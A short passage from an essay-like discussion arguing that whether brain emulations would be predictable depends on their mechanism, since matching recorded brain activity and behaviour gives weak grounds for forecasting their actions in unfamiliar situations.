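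For some purposes the mechanism doesn't matter. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of a brain–computer interface, which needs accurate predictions whatever produces them. The mechanism matters much more for the argument that emulations would be predictable because people are, since that argument is meant to cover situations in which nobody has yet observed the emulation. If the emulation only matched recordings of a person's brain and behaviour, a psychiatrist who knew the person well could forecast what it would do in familiar circumstances, but would have much less reason to trust the forecast in new ones.
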